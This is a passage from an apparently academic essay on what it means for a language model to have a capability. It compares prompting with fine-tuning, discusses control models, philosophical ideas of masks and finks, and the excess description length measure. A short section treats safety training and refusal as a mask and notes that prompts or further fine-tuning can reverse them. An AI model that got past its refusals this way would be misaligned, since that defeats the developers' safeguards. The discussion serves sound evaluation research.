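A second reply is to exclude changes that themselves provide the capability, as Greenblatt and colleagues do for prompts. Testers can partly enforce this by asking only about words that aren't in the dictionary. They also need to use enough questions to choose the prompt, and Yu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this number has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their theorem implies that for some transformer and task, a 415-token prompt can score at least 90 percentage points higher on the 1,000 questions used to choose it than on new ones.

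Testing a model on new questions can reveal that it was given a memorised list of answers, but not that a prompt taught it the method. Qiu and colleagues point out that their prompts can't contain all the answers, because a prompt is finite and the set of possible inputs may be infinite. Each prompt instead contains the whole procedure, and the transformer contributes only the ability to follow it. The rule against supplying "the answer" allows such prompts, and the cipher instruction, if "the answer" means only the correct outputs. If it also means the method, the rule may exclude worked examples, which testers routinely use to elicit capabilities.

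Natural languages raise the same problem. Petrov and colleagues expected that a model would probably fail to translate into a language it hadn't been trained on, even with many translation pairs in the prompt. But according to Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, the model could translate English into Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, when given a grammar manual for the language. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Most of the model's information about Kalamang came from the prompt, although the prompt didn't include the test translations.

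The rule is even harder to apply to fine-tuning, because a tester can't tell whether a change to billions of weights contains the answers just by reading it, as they could with a prompt.

### Subtracting what a control gains

A third reply is that the tester can avoid inspecting the change by applying it to a control model known to lack the capability and comparing the results. If the control can copy but knows no French, the dictionary also raises its score on the listed words to 100%, so the original model's score on those words isn't evidence that it knows French. The instruction to imitate a translator doesn't raise the control's score, so any gain in the original model must depend on something the control lacks.

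Researchers faced a similar problem with probing classifiers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's internal activity. Early studies often took high accuracy as evidence that the model had learned about nouns, but the probe might have learned the task from its own training. A triviality argument applies to probing too. Under idealised assumptions, a transformer's internal activity preserves all the information in its input, so a powerful enough probe could extract anything that follows from the text.

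In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang added a control task that the language model couldn't have learned. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Some probes that did well on parts of speech also learned the random labels well, so their high accuracy was weak evidence about what the language model had learned.

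A tester can show that a model is only copying from the French dictionary it was given by changing either the task (a control task) or the model (a control model) and keeping the other the same. For a control task, the tester could shuffle the translations, so that "chien" is paired with "table", and mark the answers against the shuffled list. A model that copies still scores 100%, so its score on the real dictionary is no evidence that it knows French.

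*Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prefix to probe GPT-2, an early language model, and repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2 as a control. The control did much better than chance but barely better than always guessing the most common label. The prefix had apparently learned which label was most common, and the control shows how much this raised the score. The randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments served a similar purpose. It reached 26.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, while the pre-trained version reached 68.5%. About 42 points of the higher score therefore depended on pre-training.

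The result depends heavily on which control the tester chooses. A random network lacks French, but it also can't read English or copy from a list, so it would fail even with the dictionary in its prompt. If the tester compared it with a model that can copy but lacks French, the 100-point gap between their scores would be wrongly counted as French ability. The ideal control would match the original model in everything except French, and developers can try to approximate it by filtering French out of the training data.

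Subtracting the control's score doesn't remove the need for a budget either. With unlimited changes to the weights, the original model and the control can both reach the best score that their shared architecture allows. Their difference is then zero, so every capability would count as absent. Even at moderate budgets, a ceiling on the scores can hide a real difference. If a change takes the control to 95% and the original model to 98%, the original may still have needed far less help to reach a high score.

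A gap between the two models also has more than one explanation. Suppose 200 examples raise a model's score on a new kind of puzzle to 80% but leave the control at 10%. The model may already have been able to solve such puzzles, or it may have learned the method from the examples using related skills that the control lacked.

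## Having an ability and being able to acquire one

When a model succeeds only after 200 examples, they may have brought out an ability or taught one. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, drew a similar distinction for people. He described three ways in which someone can be a "knower":

- Any human being is a potential knower, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn.
- Someone who has learned grammar is also a potential knower, but can use the knowledge at will unless something external prevents it.
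- Someone who is recognising a particular letter A at this moment is a knower in the fullest sense.

Philosophers often call the untaught person's state first potentiality and the grammarian's state second potentiality. Moving from the first to the second takes instruction, which changes the learner. Aristotle thought that using knowledge doesn't change a person in the same way, just as building a house doesn't alter the builder.

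Whether an ability was unlocked by prompting or by fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model already had it. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but it can supply knowledge the model lacks. Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang by using reference material in its prompt, more like a student with the textbook open than a speaker of the language. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it may only get a model to answer questions that it could already answer and used to decline.

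The number of examples is a better guide if we compare it with how much there is to learn. Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 French words. If it trains on ten word pairs and then translates 80% of the other 9,990 words, it resembles the grammarian, because ten pairs reveal almost nothing about the rest of the vocabulary. If it trains on 1,000 pairs, we need to check which words improve. A model that gets better at the other 9,000 words probably knew them already, while one that improves only on the 1,000 has memorized those pairs. A million examples would cover each word a hundred times, which could teach the whole vocabulary to a model that knew no French. Success would then be weak evidence of what the model knew before, although even a fluent model might need that many examples if the training method was inefficient.

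For other tasks, ten examples are plenty to learn from. A model that knows the alphabet could work out from one enciphered sentence that each letter has moved three places. It would resemble Aristotle's untaught person but learn much faster. Some cases fall between his two states. A person who spoke French as a child and needs a month of practice to recover it isn't a beginner, but can't use French at will either.

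### What a model would do if it tried

A language model has no obvious counterpart to using knowledge "at will". One way to supply a counterpart comes from an old account of human ability, which holds that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the conditional analysis and quotes an early version from David Hume. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt it to models without assuming that a model has a will. In their version, a model M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across many test questions:

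if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.

Harding and Sharadin identify M with its weights and architecture. They count everything else as background conditions, including the program that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking each new token, the prompt, and any filters the developer has placed around the model. They make this division because testers routinely vary these things, and they regard the choice as largely a convention. If some part of the set-up stayed the same in every test, they would be willing to count it as part of the model.

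Without the "if" clause, Harding and Sharadin's definition would say that M can do X if it reliably does X in some set of conditions. They think most machine-learning practitioners assume something like this. This shorter definition has the same form as the one with a class of changes and a budget, but allows changes only to the prompt and other settings. They add the clause because a reliable success can be a coincidence. A man who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will label them all correctly, even if he can't detect a forgery he hasn't seen before. They cite a comparable result for BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by following three crude rules. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

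Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test of whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that doesn't imply any effort or intention. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gives the right answer to 23 + 34, but it also gives 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. A model can also try and fail, because the test doesn't require the answer to be right.

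The same approach can show that a model is copying from a French dictionary in its prompt. When the tester alters an entry, the model's answer changes even though the French word still means the same thing. A model fluent in French might also follow the altered entry, in which case the tester would have to remove the dictionary to find out whether the model can translate without it. But the test doesn't exclude an instruction that explains how a cipher works. A model that follows the instruction is shifting letters, so it counts as able to use the cipher even if it learned the method from the prompt.

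Harding and Sharadin would have testers score only the outputs that are attempts at the task. If a model attempts 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 48 right, its score is 96%. They warn that so few attempts are weak evidence. Even if the 50 questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to over 99%, and the sample may not be random, since the model might attempt only the easy questions.

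If lucky successes don't count, the ordinary score is the product of two factors:

score = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

A model that attempts 10% of the questions and succeeds in 60% of its attempts scores 6%. If worked examples lead it to attempt 90%, it scores 54% without being any better at the task. Harding and Sharadin think this is partly how worked examples help, whereas chain-of-thought prompting makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Their account of worked examples fits Hou's view that OLMo-2 1B failed at arithmetic because it didn't enter "answer mode". But a prompt can affect both how often a model attempts a task and how often its attempts succeed, and the grammar manual for Kalamang must have improved the quality of Gemini's attempts.

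They treat fine-tuning differently from prompting. Because they identify a model by its weights, they count a fine-tuned model as a new model, and they see only a difference of degree between adjusting a model and training a new one from its weights. The fine-tuned model's success is therefore indirect evidence about the original. The evidence is stronger if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount needed could indicate how hard an ability is to elicit. Under the budgeted definition, by contrast, a model has a capability if fine-tuning within the budget unlocks it, even if no prompt would have made the original model succeed.

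### Refusal as a mask

Philosophers have found problems with conditional analyses by studying simpler properties, such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Bird (2004) describes two kinds of exception, which he calls finks and antidotes. An antidote stops a poison from killing the person who swallowed it, but the substance is still a poison. Mark Johnston had earlier called the same kind of interference a mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass in packing material, which stops a blow from breaking the glass without changing the glass's structure.

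A content filter that blocks a model's harmful replies is a mask in this sense. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that never fails. The model keeps its general ability to write the harmful text, but nobody can use that ability in the filtered product. Philosophers make the same distinction for people, such as a trained tennis player who has the general ability to serve but can't serve now because she has no racquet.

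Safety training changes a model's weights, so refusal is part of the model, unlike the packing that protects a glass. Some philosophers deny that a thing can mask its own dispositions. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, consider the suggestion that people are disposed to follow a rule, such as the rule for addition, but that their other dispositions sometimes interfere. They reject it because at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the person. Their argument would imply that a language model with permanent, built-in refusal has no masked disposition to give the harmful answer. Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, have criticised this kind of view.

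The dispute matters less when a prompt gets past the refusal, because the model then shows the ability with its weights unchanged. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that ordinary safety training leaves abilities in place. Such training makes few updates compared with earlier training, its usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and both prompts and further fine-tuning can reverse its effects. In their terms, the training makes the model less likely to try. Experiments on models that refuse can test this for particular skills.

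Perfect refusal is harder for Harding and Sharadin to handle. Suppose no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so it seems to have the ability under the conditional analysis. Yet they think people would want to say the training had removed that ability. Keith Lehrer made the same objection about humans. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. That person would take one if they chose to, but they can't choose to.

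Harding and Sharadin point to a possible amendment, proposed by Mandelkern and colleagues in 2017, which requires that some action be "practically available" to the agent such that trying to perform it would normally lead to X. For a text-only model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. If a model always refuses, that probability is close to zero for every prompt, so the model would lack the ability under the amended analysis. The budgeted definition still counts the ability as present if fine-tuning within the budget restores it. The amended analysis, like Greenblatt and colleagues' prompt-only definition, therefore suits private models better than open-weight ones.

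Some philosophers have tried to avoid the conditional analysis's problems by defining an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this account has some of the same problems.

### Fine-tuning as a fink

A fink changes a thing when someone tests it. C. B. Martin's example is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire conducts when tested, although it was dead until then. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this a finkish lack of a disposition, because the test gives the wire the property it lacked. Fine-tuning can do the same to a model. If a tester trains a model on 200 solved puzzles to find out whether it can solve puzzles, the training may produce the skill that the test then detects.

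Martin's device also works in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. Similarly, fine-tuning on poor examples might damage the skill being tested, so a model that fails afterwards may have been able to do the task before. Unlike someone touching the wire, testers can check for this, because training and testing are separate steps and they can keep a copy of the original model to compare with the fine-tuned one.

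Lewis's solution is to look at the property that helps cause the response. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has some property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B together would cause it to break. Martin's dead wire has no such property, because the device has to add it. For a model, B would be some structure in the original weights that remains through fine-tuning and produces the right answers afterwards. If fine-tuning only stopped the model from refusing, the structure that solves the puzzles should be the same before and after.

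Lewis's account is difficult to apply here because almost every fine-tuned skill depends on some structure from the original model. A model that has just learned a cipher still uses what it knew about the alphabet. That knowledge helps cause the right answers, but before the training it enabled the model to learn the cipher, not to use it. A researcher would need to identify what the original structure could do without the new training, which is much harder for a neural network than for a glass.

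Lewis also describes a glass that, if struck, would lose one basis for fragility and immediately gain another. The glass was fragile all along and would break, but the original basis for its fragility wouldn't cause the break. Similarly, a model might add numbers by one method, and fine-tuning might replace that method with another. The tester would correctly conclude that the original model could add, but the fine-tuned model's success wouldn't be good evidence of that.

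### Assumptions behind the budgeted definition

The budgeted definition assumes that one successful change is enough. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10⁴⁵. Requiring a high score on many new questions rules out this kind of luck, but not crude rules like BERT's, which worked on most of the test. The tester therefore also needs questions on which such shortcuts give wrong answers. With both safeguards, one successful change is good evidence that the changed model can do the task.

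The definition also attributes the changed model's abilities to the original. This may be wrong if fine-tuning makes a new model, or if it acts as a fink, giving the model an ability only when someone tests for it. The best reply is that the risk is the same either way, because a developer who publishes the weights gives an attacker everything except the training examples. Anyone who replies this way gives up the claim that the original model has the ability and claims only that people can give it the ability. That can be the wrong measure for other purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model could plan a cyberattack on its own needs to know what it can do with its present weights, unless it can also retrain itself.

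Finally, success on a small budget shows that the model already had the ability only if a small change can't supply it, and the cipher is a counterexample. A short instruction or ten examples carry little information, so the model must have supplied everything else the task requires, but that may be only the component skills. A model that learns quickly can reach the same score after ten examples as one that already had the ability. The two may be equally worrying if the goal is to estimate how easily someone could make a model dangerous. Telling them apart requires measuring how much of the skill came from the examples, which Donoway and colleagues developed their information measure to do.

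### Counting only present behaviour

Some researchers define a capability by what a model already does. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test questions that share similar conditions. A single failure doesn't show that a capability is missing, because the question may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the answer. Consistent failure across similar questions is better evidence that the model lacks the capability.

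There is a good answer to the objection that this view ignores latent abilities. A fine-tuned model is a different model, and testers can evaluate it separately. They would then have a measured score for every model and wouldn't need to argue about what any of them "really" contains. Similarly, a car inspector reports on the car as it is, not on how fast it would go with a different engine.

The trouble is that a developer has to decide whether to release the weights before other people have made their fine-tuned versions. The developer can make and test some versions in advance, but must then choose which changes to try and how much effort to put into them, as the budgeted definition also requires. The present-behaviour view is adequate and simpler for a product that customers can only use through a fixed interface.

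### Capability as a matter of degree

Another view is that there is no fact about whether a model has a capability beyond how often it succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) assigns each problem a probability that the model will solve it. Problems with a probability near zero are practically impossible for the model, those above a chosen threshold are reliably solvable, and the model is still learning to solve those in between.

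Work on dispositions supports this view. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that one object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. An object is simply "fragile" if that proportion is large enough, and context determines how large it must be. Romy Jaster similarly argues that a person's ability depends on how often they succeed in the relevant situations in which they intend to. On this view, once we know how often OLMo-2 1B solves school mathematics problems with each prompt, there is nothing more to discover about whether it "can" solve them.

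A defender of the budgeted definition can accept nearly all of this. The target level and the budget are thresholds that people choose for a purpose, and plotting scores against budgets gives more information than a yes or no. But the degree view also has a problem, because a proportion depends on which cases one counts. Most strings of twenty tokens are gibberish, so if every possible prompt counted equally, almost every model would have almost no capability. The proportion would also differ between the prompts that ordinary customers write and those that a skilled attacker would try. The number of attempts also matters, as it did for Codex.

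### Capability as belonging to a model and its user

The third alternative is that a capability belongs to a model together with its user and tools. It draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay mainly about misuse. They point out that a phishing email is much like any other email, because the malicious part is usually the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. Someone planning a biological attack can find information online, but still has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying how people will use the model. They allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

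Their essay is about safety, but similar reasoning applies to capabilities. No language model can run a phishing campaign without a way to send messages and a place to host the fake page. Harding and Sharadin also separate the claim that a model can write malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can write malware by using it, and the second could be true even if the first is false. The reasoning applies more strongly to fine-tuning, because if an expert writes 200 examples and the model then succeeds, the expert's knowledge is part of the explanation, just as Martin's device is part of the reason the dead wire conducts.

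This view also changes which tests are worth running. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking whether someone could misuse a model is pointless, because the answer is always yes. They would rather have testers build complete attack methods and watch for new things attackers can do with AI. They praise an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, but object that it left out access to a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

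The model itself can still matter. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and rejects blanket statements that exclude either. Capabilities call for the same flexibility. Suppose an analyst solves 3 of 40 hacking problems with one model and 25 with another, using the same tools and amount of time. The choice of model explains the difference, even if neither model could have solved any problems alone. A beginner might solve none with either, so the comparison holds only for users with similar skills. The budgeted definition can account for this if the tester specifies who makes the changes as well as which changes they may make. "A beginner writing prompts for a day" and "an expert fine-tuning for a month" are different budgets, and a model may have a capability under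 only one of them.

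## Telling elicitation from teaching

Two models can reach the same score after fine-tuning but improve at very different rates. A model that already had the ability should start predicting the right answers after very few examples, while one that lacked it should keep predicting badly for much longer. Donoway and colleagues measure this difference in bits using excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training examples.

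### Loss as the length of a code

When the loss is computed with base-2 logarithms, the loss on a correct answer is also the number of bits the answer takes up in an efficient code based on the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, one with a probability of 1/16 takes four, and one with a probability of 1 takes none.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model, the same training program and the same questions. Only Alice has the correct answers, called labels. She encodes the first label using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, who decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that example, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next label. After the last label, Bob can finish the training and have the same fine-tuned model as Alice. This may take only a few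 hundred bits, whereas sending the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 14 gigabytes.

The number of bits Alice sends is the sum of the losses over the first pass through the data, each measured before the model trains on that label. Some of these bits don't improve the model, because even the finished model can't predict new answers perfectly. EDL therefore subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

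EDL = sum of the n losses − n × final model's average loss on new examples

Suppose a model trains on four labels, with losses of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits in turn, and its final loss on new examples is 0.5 bits per label. The training losses total 6 bits and the losses on four new labels would total 2, so the EDL is 4 bits. A second model trains on 400 labels while its loss falls evenly from 4 bits to 0.5. Its training losses average 2.25 bits per label, or 900 in total, and the losses on 400 new labels would total 200, so the EDL is 700 bits. Both models improved by 3.5 bits per label, but the second absorbed 175 times as much information.

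The table shows what the EDL of both models would be with other amounts of data if the loss on new examples always matched the current training loss and stayed at 0.5 bits once it got there.

| Labels | EDL, first model | Per label | EDL, second model | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 bits | 1 | 0.07 bits | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4 bits | 0.04 | 44 bits | 0.44 |
| 200 | 4 bits | 0.02 | 175 bits | 0.88 |
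| 400 | 4 bits | 0.01 | 700 bits | 1.75 |
| 4,000 | 4 bits | 0.001 | 700 bits | 0.18 |

Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to look like the first model, with EDL per example falling as the dataset grows. In teaching, they think it may rise before it falls. It can rise because each label contributes its code length minus the final loss, so when more data lowers the final loss, every earlier label contributes more.

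A low EDL doesn't by itself show elicitation. EDL is also low for a model that learned nothing, and for one that could already do the task without fine-tuning, because its loss can't fall much. The tester therefore has to compare the EDL with the improvement.

Training often makes several passes through the same data. Only the first pass counts towards the sum, but later passes can lower the final loss and so raise the EDL. If later passes lowered the second model's loss on new examples to 0.3 bits, its EDL would be 780. If the model instead memorised its training data and its loss on new examples rose to 2.5 bits, the EDL would be −100. The model would still predict better than it did before training, but worse than its average during the first pass. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to increase the loss on new examples.

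EDL adapts an earlier measure, surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021. SDL subtracts n times L*, the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's weights could reach. The two are related by

EDL = SDL + n × (L* − final loss on new examples).

The last term can't be positive, so EDL is never larger than SDL. If L* were 0.2 bits for the second model, its SDL would be 820 bits and its EDL would be 700 bits. Testers usually don't know L*, but they can calculate EDL from a training log and a test.

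Per label, the difference between the two measures is L* minus the final loss, which shrinks to zero if training approaches the best possible loss. (The paper's convergence theorem has an extra factor of n here, which appears to be a slip because it conflicts with the definitions.) The total difference can still grow. If the final loss is 1/√n bits above the best, the totals differ by 20 bits at 400 labels and 100 bits at 10,000.

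### Random labels and known rules

Suppose someone randomly assigns answers to 1,000 four-option questions. A model that gives each option the same probability needs 2 bits per label, or 2,000 in total. It would need just as many for 1,000 new labels, so its EDL is zero. *Requential Coding*, which proposes another way to compress trained models, points out that the sum of the losses alone can be large for unpredictable data no matter how much the model learns. Subtracting the final loss corrects for this on average.

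Chance still affects any single measurement. If the number of bits needed to encode each label typically varies by about one, the total for 400 labels varies by about 20. That variation hardly matters for an EDL of 700 bits but would obscure an EDL of 4 bits. An error of 0.02 bits per label in the final loss would add another 8 bits of error. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, particularly for small datasets, and a tester can also average over many training sets.

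A single example can be very informative if the model can already apply several rules and the example shows which one to use. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so encoding that label takes 3 bits, and the label identifies the rule. If the rule determines every answer, the model now answers every later question correctly with zero loss, though the EDL is only 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example may be enough to show which kind of response the tester wants.

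The claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule can exceed the label's own entropy is too strong. Mutual information is an average and can't be larger than either entropy, so a yes-or-no label can't average more than one bit. In the example with eight rules, "yes" gives 3 bits, but "no" has a probability of 7/8 and gives only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

### Many concepts to cover

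Other tasks consist of many separate things to learn. Donoway and colleagues model a task with K concepts, where seeing one example of a concept lowers the loss on it by Δ bits and doesn't help with any other. If the examples come from the concepts at random, then after n of them

EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and 3.5 bits each, EDL per example is 0.16 bits after 10 examples and 0.92 after 100. It peaks at 1.04 after about 179 examples and falls to 0.67 after 500. Total EDL levels off at 350 bits. At the peak, the examples have covered about 83% of the concepts, and covering them all would take 519 examples on average. Learning foreign vocabulary is close to this model, since learning one word usually reveals little about the others.

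The average can also hide an important gain on a rare topic. If a model learns a rule that saves 3.5 bits on 1% of the questions, its average loss falls by only 0.035 bits. A dangerous skill that a general test rarely covers could therefore improve a lot with little effect on the EDL. To detect the improvement, the tester has to measure that skill separately.

### Format before substance

Fine-tuning often teaches a model how to present its answers before it teaches the answers. Suppose a model trains on 20 arithmetic problems with answers of the form "The answer is 57". The words take 8 bits to encode in the first example and none afterwards, while the number takes 6 bits in every example, in both training and new problems. The 20 training labels take 128 bits and 20 new ones would take 120, so the EDL is 8 bits even though the model has learned no arithmetic. If the tester scores only the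 numbers, the EDL is zero.

EDL per example falls once the model has learned the format and rises later as it learns the substance, so the start of a long course of teaching can look like elicitation. A model can get the format right without the substance, as when OLMo-2 1B formatted most of its responses correctly in Hou's tests but got almost none of the numbers right. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand, such as by putting a few examples in the prompt.

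Scoring only the answers still captures elicitation. If seeing the format helps the model recognise a kind of problem it can already solve, the model also gets better at predicting the numbers in the answers, and the EDL includes that improvement.

### Experiments on trained models

Donoway tested these ideas in a companion study, *Bits That Count*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories written by language models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

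*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had a capability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large share of its best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that, across model families and sizes, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. EDL fell almost to zero when the labels were shuffled at random, so it wasn't simply measuring the amount of training.

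The most persuasive experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. Training the model on a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, switched a task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. The target task stayed the same, and the experimenter knew that one version of the model had received the skill. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because some tasks may need more information for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. The design is the reverse of using a control model, which is known to lack the capability.

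The result may not apply equally well to every latent capability. A model that has just been explicitly trained on multiplication can probably reuse that skill easily. A skill learned in fragments from web pages could take more information to elicit, and its EDL might fall between the two patterns.

Donoway and colleagues also measured when a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. They report that this happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, that means 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and more than 100,000 in teaching. They suggest the adapter runs out of capacity, but say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still open.

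Limited adapter capacity seems unlikely to explain the lower threshold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, found that adapters can store a couple of bits per trainable parameter, depending on their position in the model. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter at the elicitation threshold would be 0.5% to 5% full. The comparison is rough because Tan and colleagues measured memorised data, while EDL counts only information that helps with new examples. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, suggests another possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching, based on how performance improves with the number of trained parameters.

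### Dependence on the training method

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and data. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. If a lower learning rate made the first model's loss fall evenly over 40 labels instead of almost at once, its EDL would be 70 bits instead of 4, although the model had the same ability before training.

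Batch size has a similar effect. Training programs usually update the weights after a batch of examples, so the original model has to encode every label in the first batch. If a batch has 32 labels and each takes 3.5 bits more to encode than the final loss, the EDL is at least 112 bits even if the first update fully unlocks the ability. A tester using batches this large couldn't detect elicitation that needed only 4 bits.

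Gradient training can also be a poor way to learn simple rules. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that a search through possible programs can learn a rule from relatively few examples if a short program can express it, although the search may take too long to be practical. Gradient training avoids the search, but it can need exponentially many examples for some families of short programs. The EDL could then be very high even for a rule that a person could write in one line.

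A low EDL with a large improvement is stronger evidence of elicitation than a high EDL is of teaching, because when EDL is high, another training method might have reached the same performance with much less information. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks. This helps, but a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another.

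The pattern of EDL per example can also depend on which dataset sizes the tester tries, so the number of examples at the peak is more informative than whether there is a peak. Suppose a model already has an ability, but its loss falls evenly over 40 examples before the ability fully appears. EDL per example then rises until 40 examples and falls afterward. A tester whose smallest dataset has 50 examples would see only the fall and infer elicitation, while one who starts with 5 would see the rise and might infer teaching.

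### Mixed cases and cheap lessons

Many tasks need some skills that a model has and others that it lacks. Suppose a model already knows the material in half of a test and can use it after absorbing 4 bits. The other half is new, and the loss on it falls evenly from 4 bits per label to 0.5 over 200 labels, which adds 350 bits. The combined EDL is 354 bits, about 99% of it from the new material. Half of the test could be unlocked with almost no data, but a tester who saw only the total could mistake the whole gain for teaching. Measuring the two halves separately would show the difference, if the tester knows how to divide the questions.

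Separating skills is harder when every question needs all of them. A model might know how to do each step of a chemical calculation but not the order to do them in. If a few examples supply the order, they teach the model something new and also make use of what it already knew. The EDL measures how much the model absorbed from the labels, but it doesn't separate the parts of the finished skill that the model already had from those it learned.

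Teaching can resemble elicitation when the model has very little to learn. For example, a model might know the alphabet and consider 25 possible shifts of its letters equally likely. One enciphered sentence can show which shift is correct, and choosing among 25 takes about 4.6 bits. Even if the model had never deciphered a message before, its EDL would be close to that of a model that had practised the cipher and only needed to be told to use it.

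Consider an ideal learner that gives each possible rule a probability before it sees any examples. If the correct rule determines every label, then learning it costs at most

−log₂(initial probability of the correct rule) bits.

An ideal learner needs at most 3 bits to learn a rule it initially gives a probability of one in eight, at most 20 bits if the probability is one in a million, and at most about 100 if it is one in 10³⁰. The scale is continuous, and Donoway and colleagues don't say how many bits mark the change from elicitation to teaching. Language models aren't ideal learners, but the example shows why you can't tell from a low EDL whether a model already had a skill or was just good at learning it. In both cases, the model needs little information because it already gave the correct rule a fairly high probability.

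A stronger model can also help a weaker one a lot with very few bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a more capable one yes-or-no questions. With ten bits or fewer, it closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The small model probably already had some of the knowledge it needed, but the replies also gave it access to the stronger model's judgement. Ten yes-or-no replies can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and two can identify the right option in a four-option question. The number of bits isn't directly comparable with an EDL, because these bits helped improve particular responses, while a fine-tune has to work on new examples.

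EDL can also miss what a model learns from the training questions, because Bob already has them and only the labels count. Suppose each question came with a page explaining how to solve it. The labels might then be easy to predict, and the EDL low, even if the model learned the method from those pages. A tester therefore needs to check what the questions contain as well as how many bits the answers require. So far, EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would need further work.

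Task complexity doesn't depend on a training run, because it is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. But a short program could also teach the model something new that takes little code to express.

### Locating or learning a task in context

Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, but they too may either help a model locate a task it can already do or teach it a new one. A tester can adapt the EDL calculation by recording the model's loss on each answer before adding that answer to the prompt, then measuring the loss on new questions with all the examples in place.

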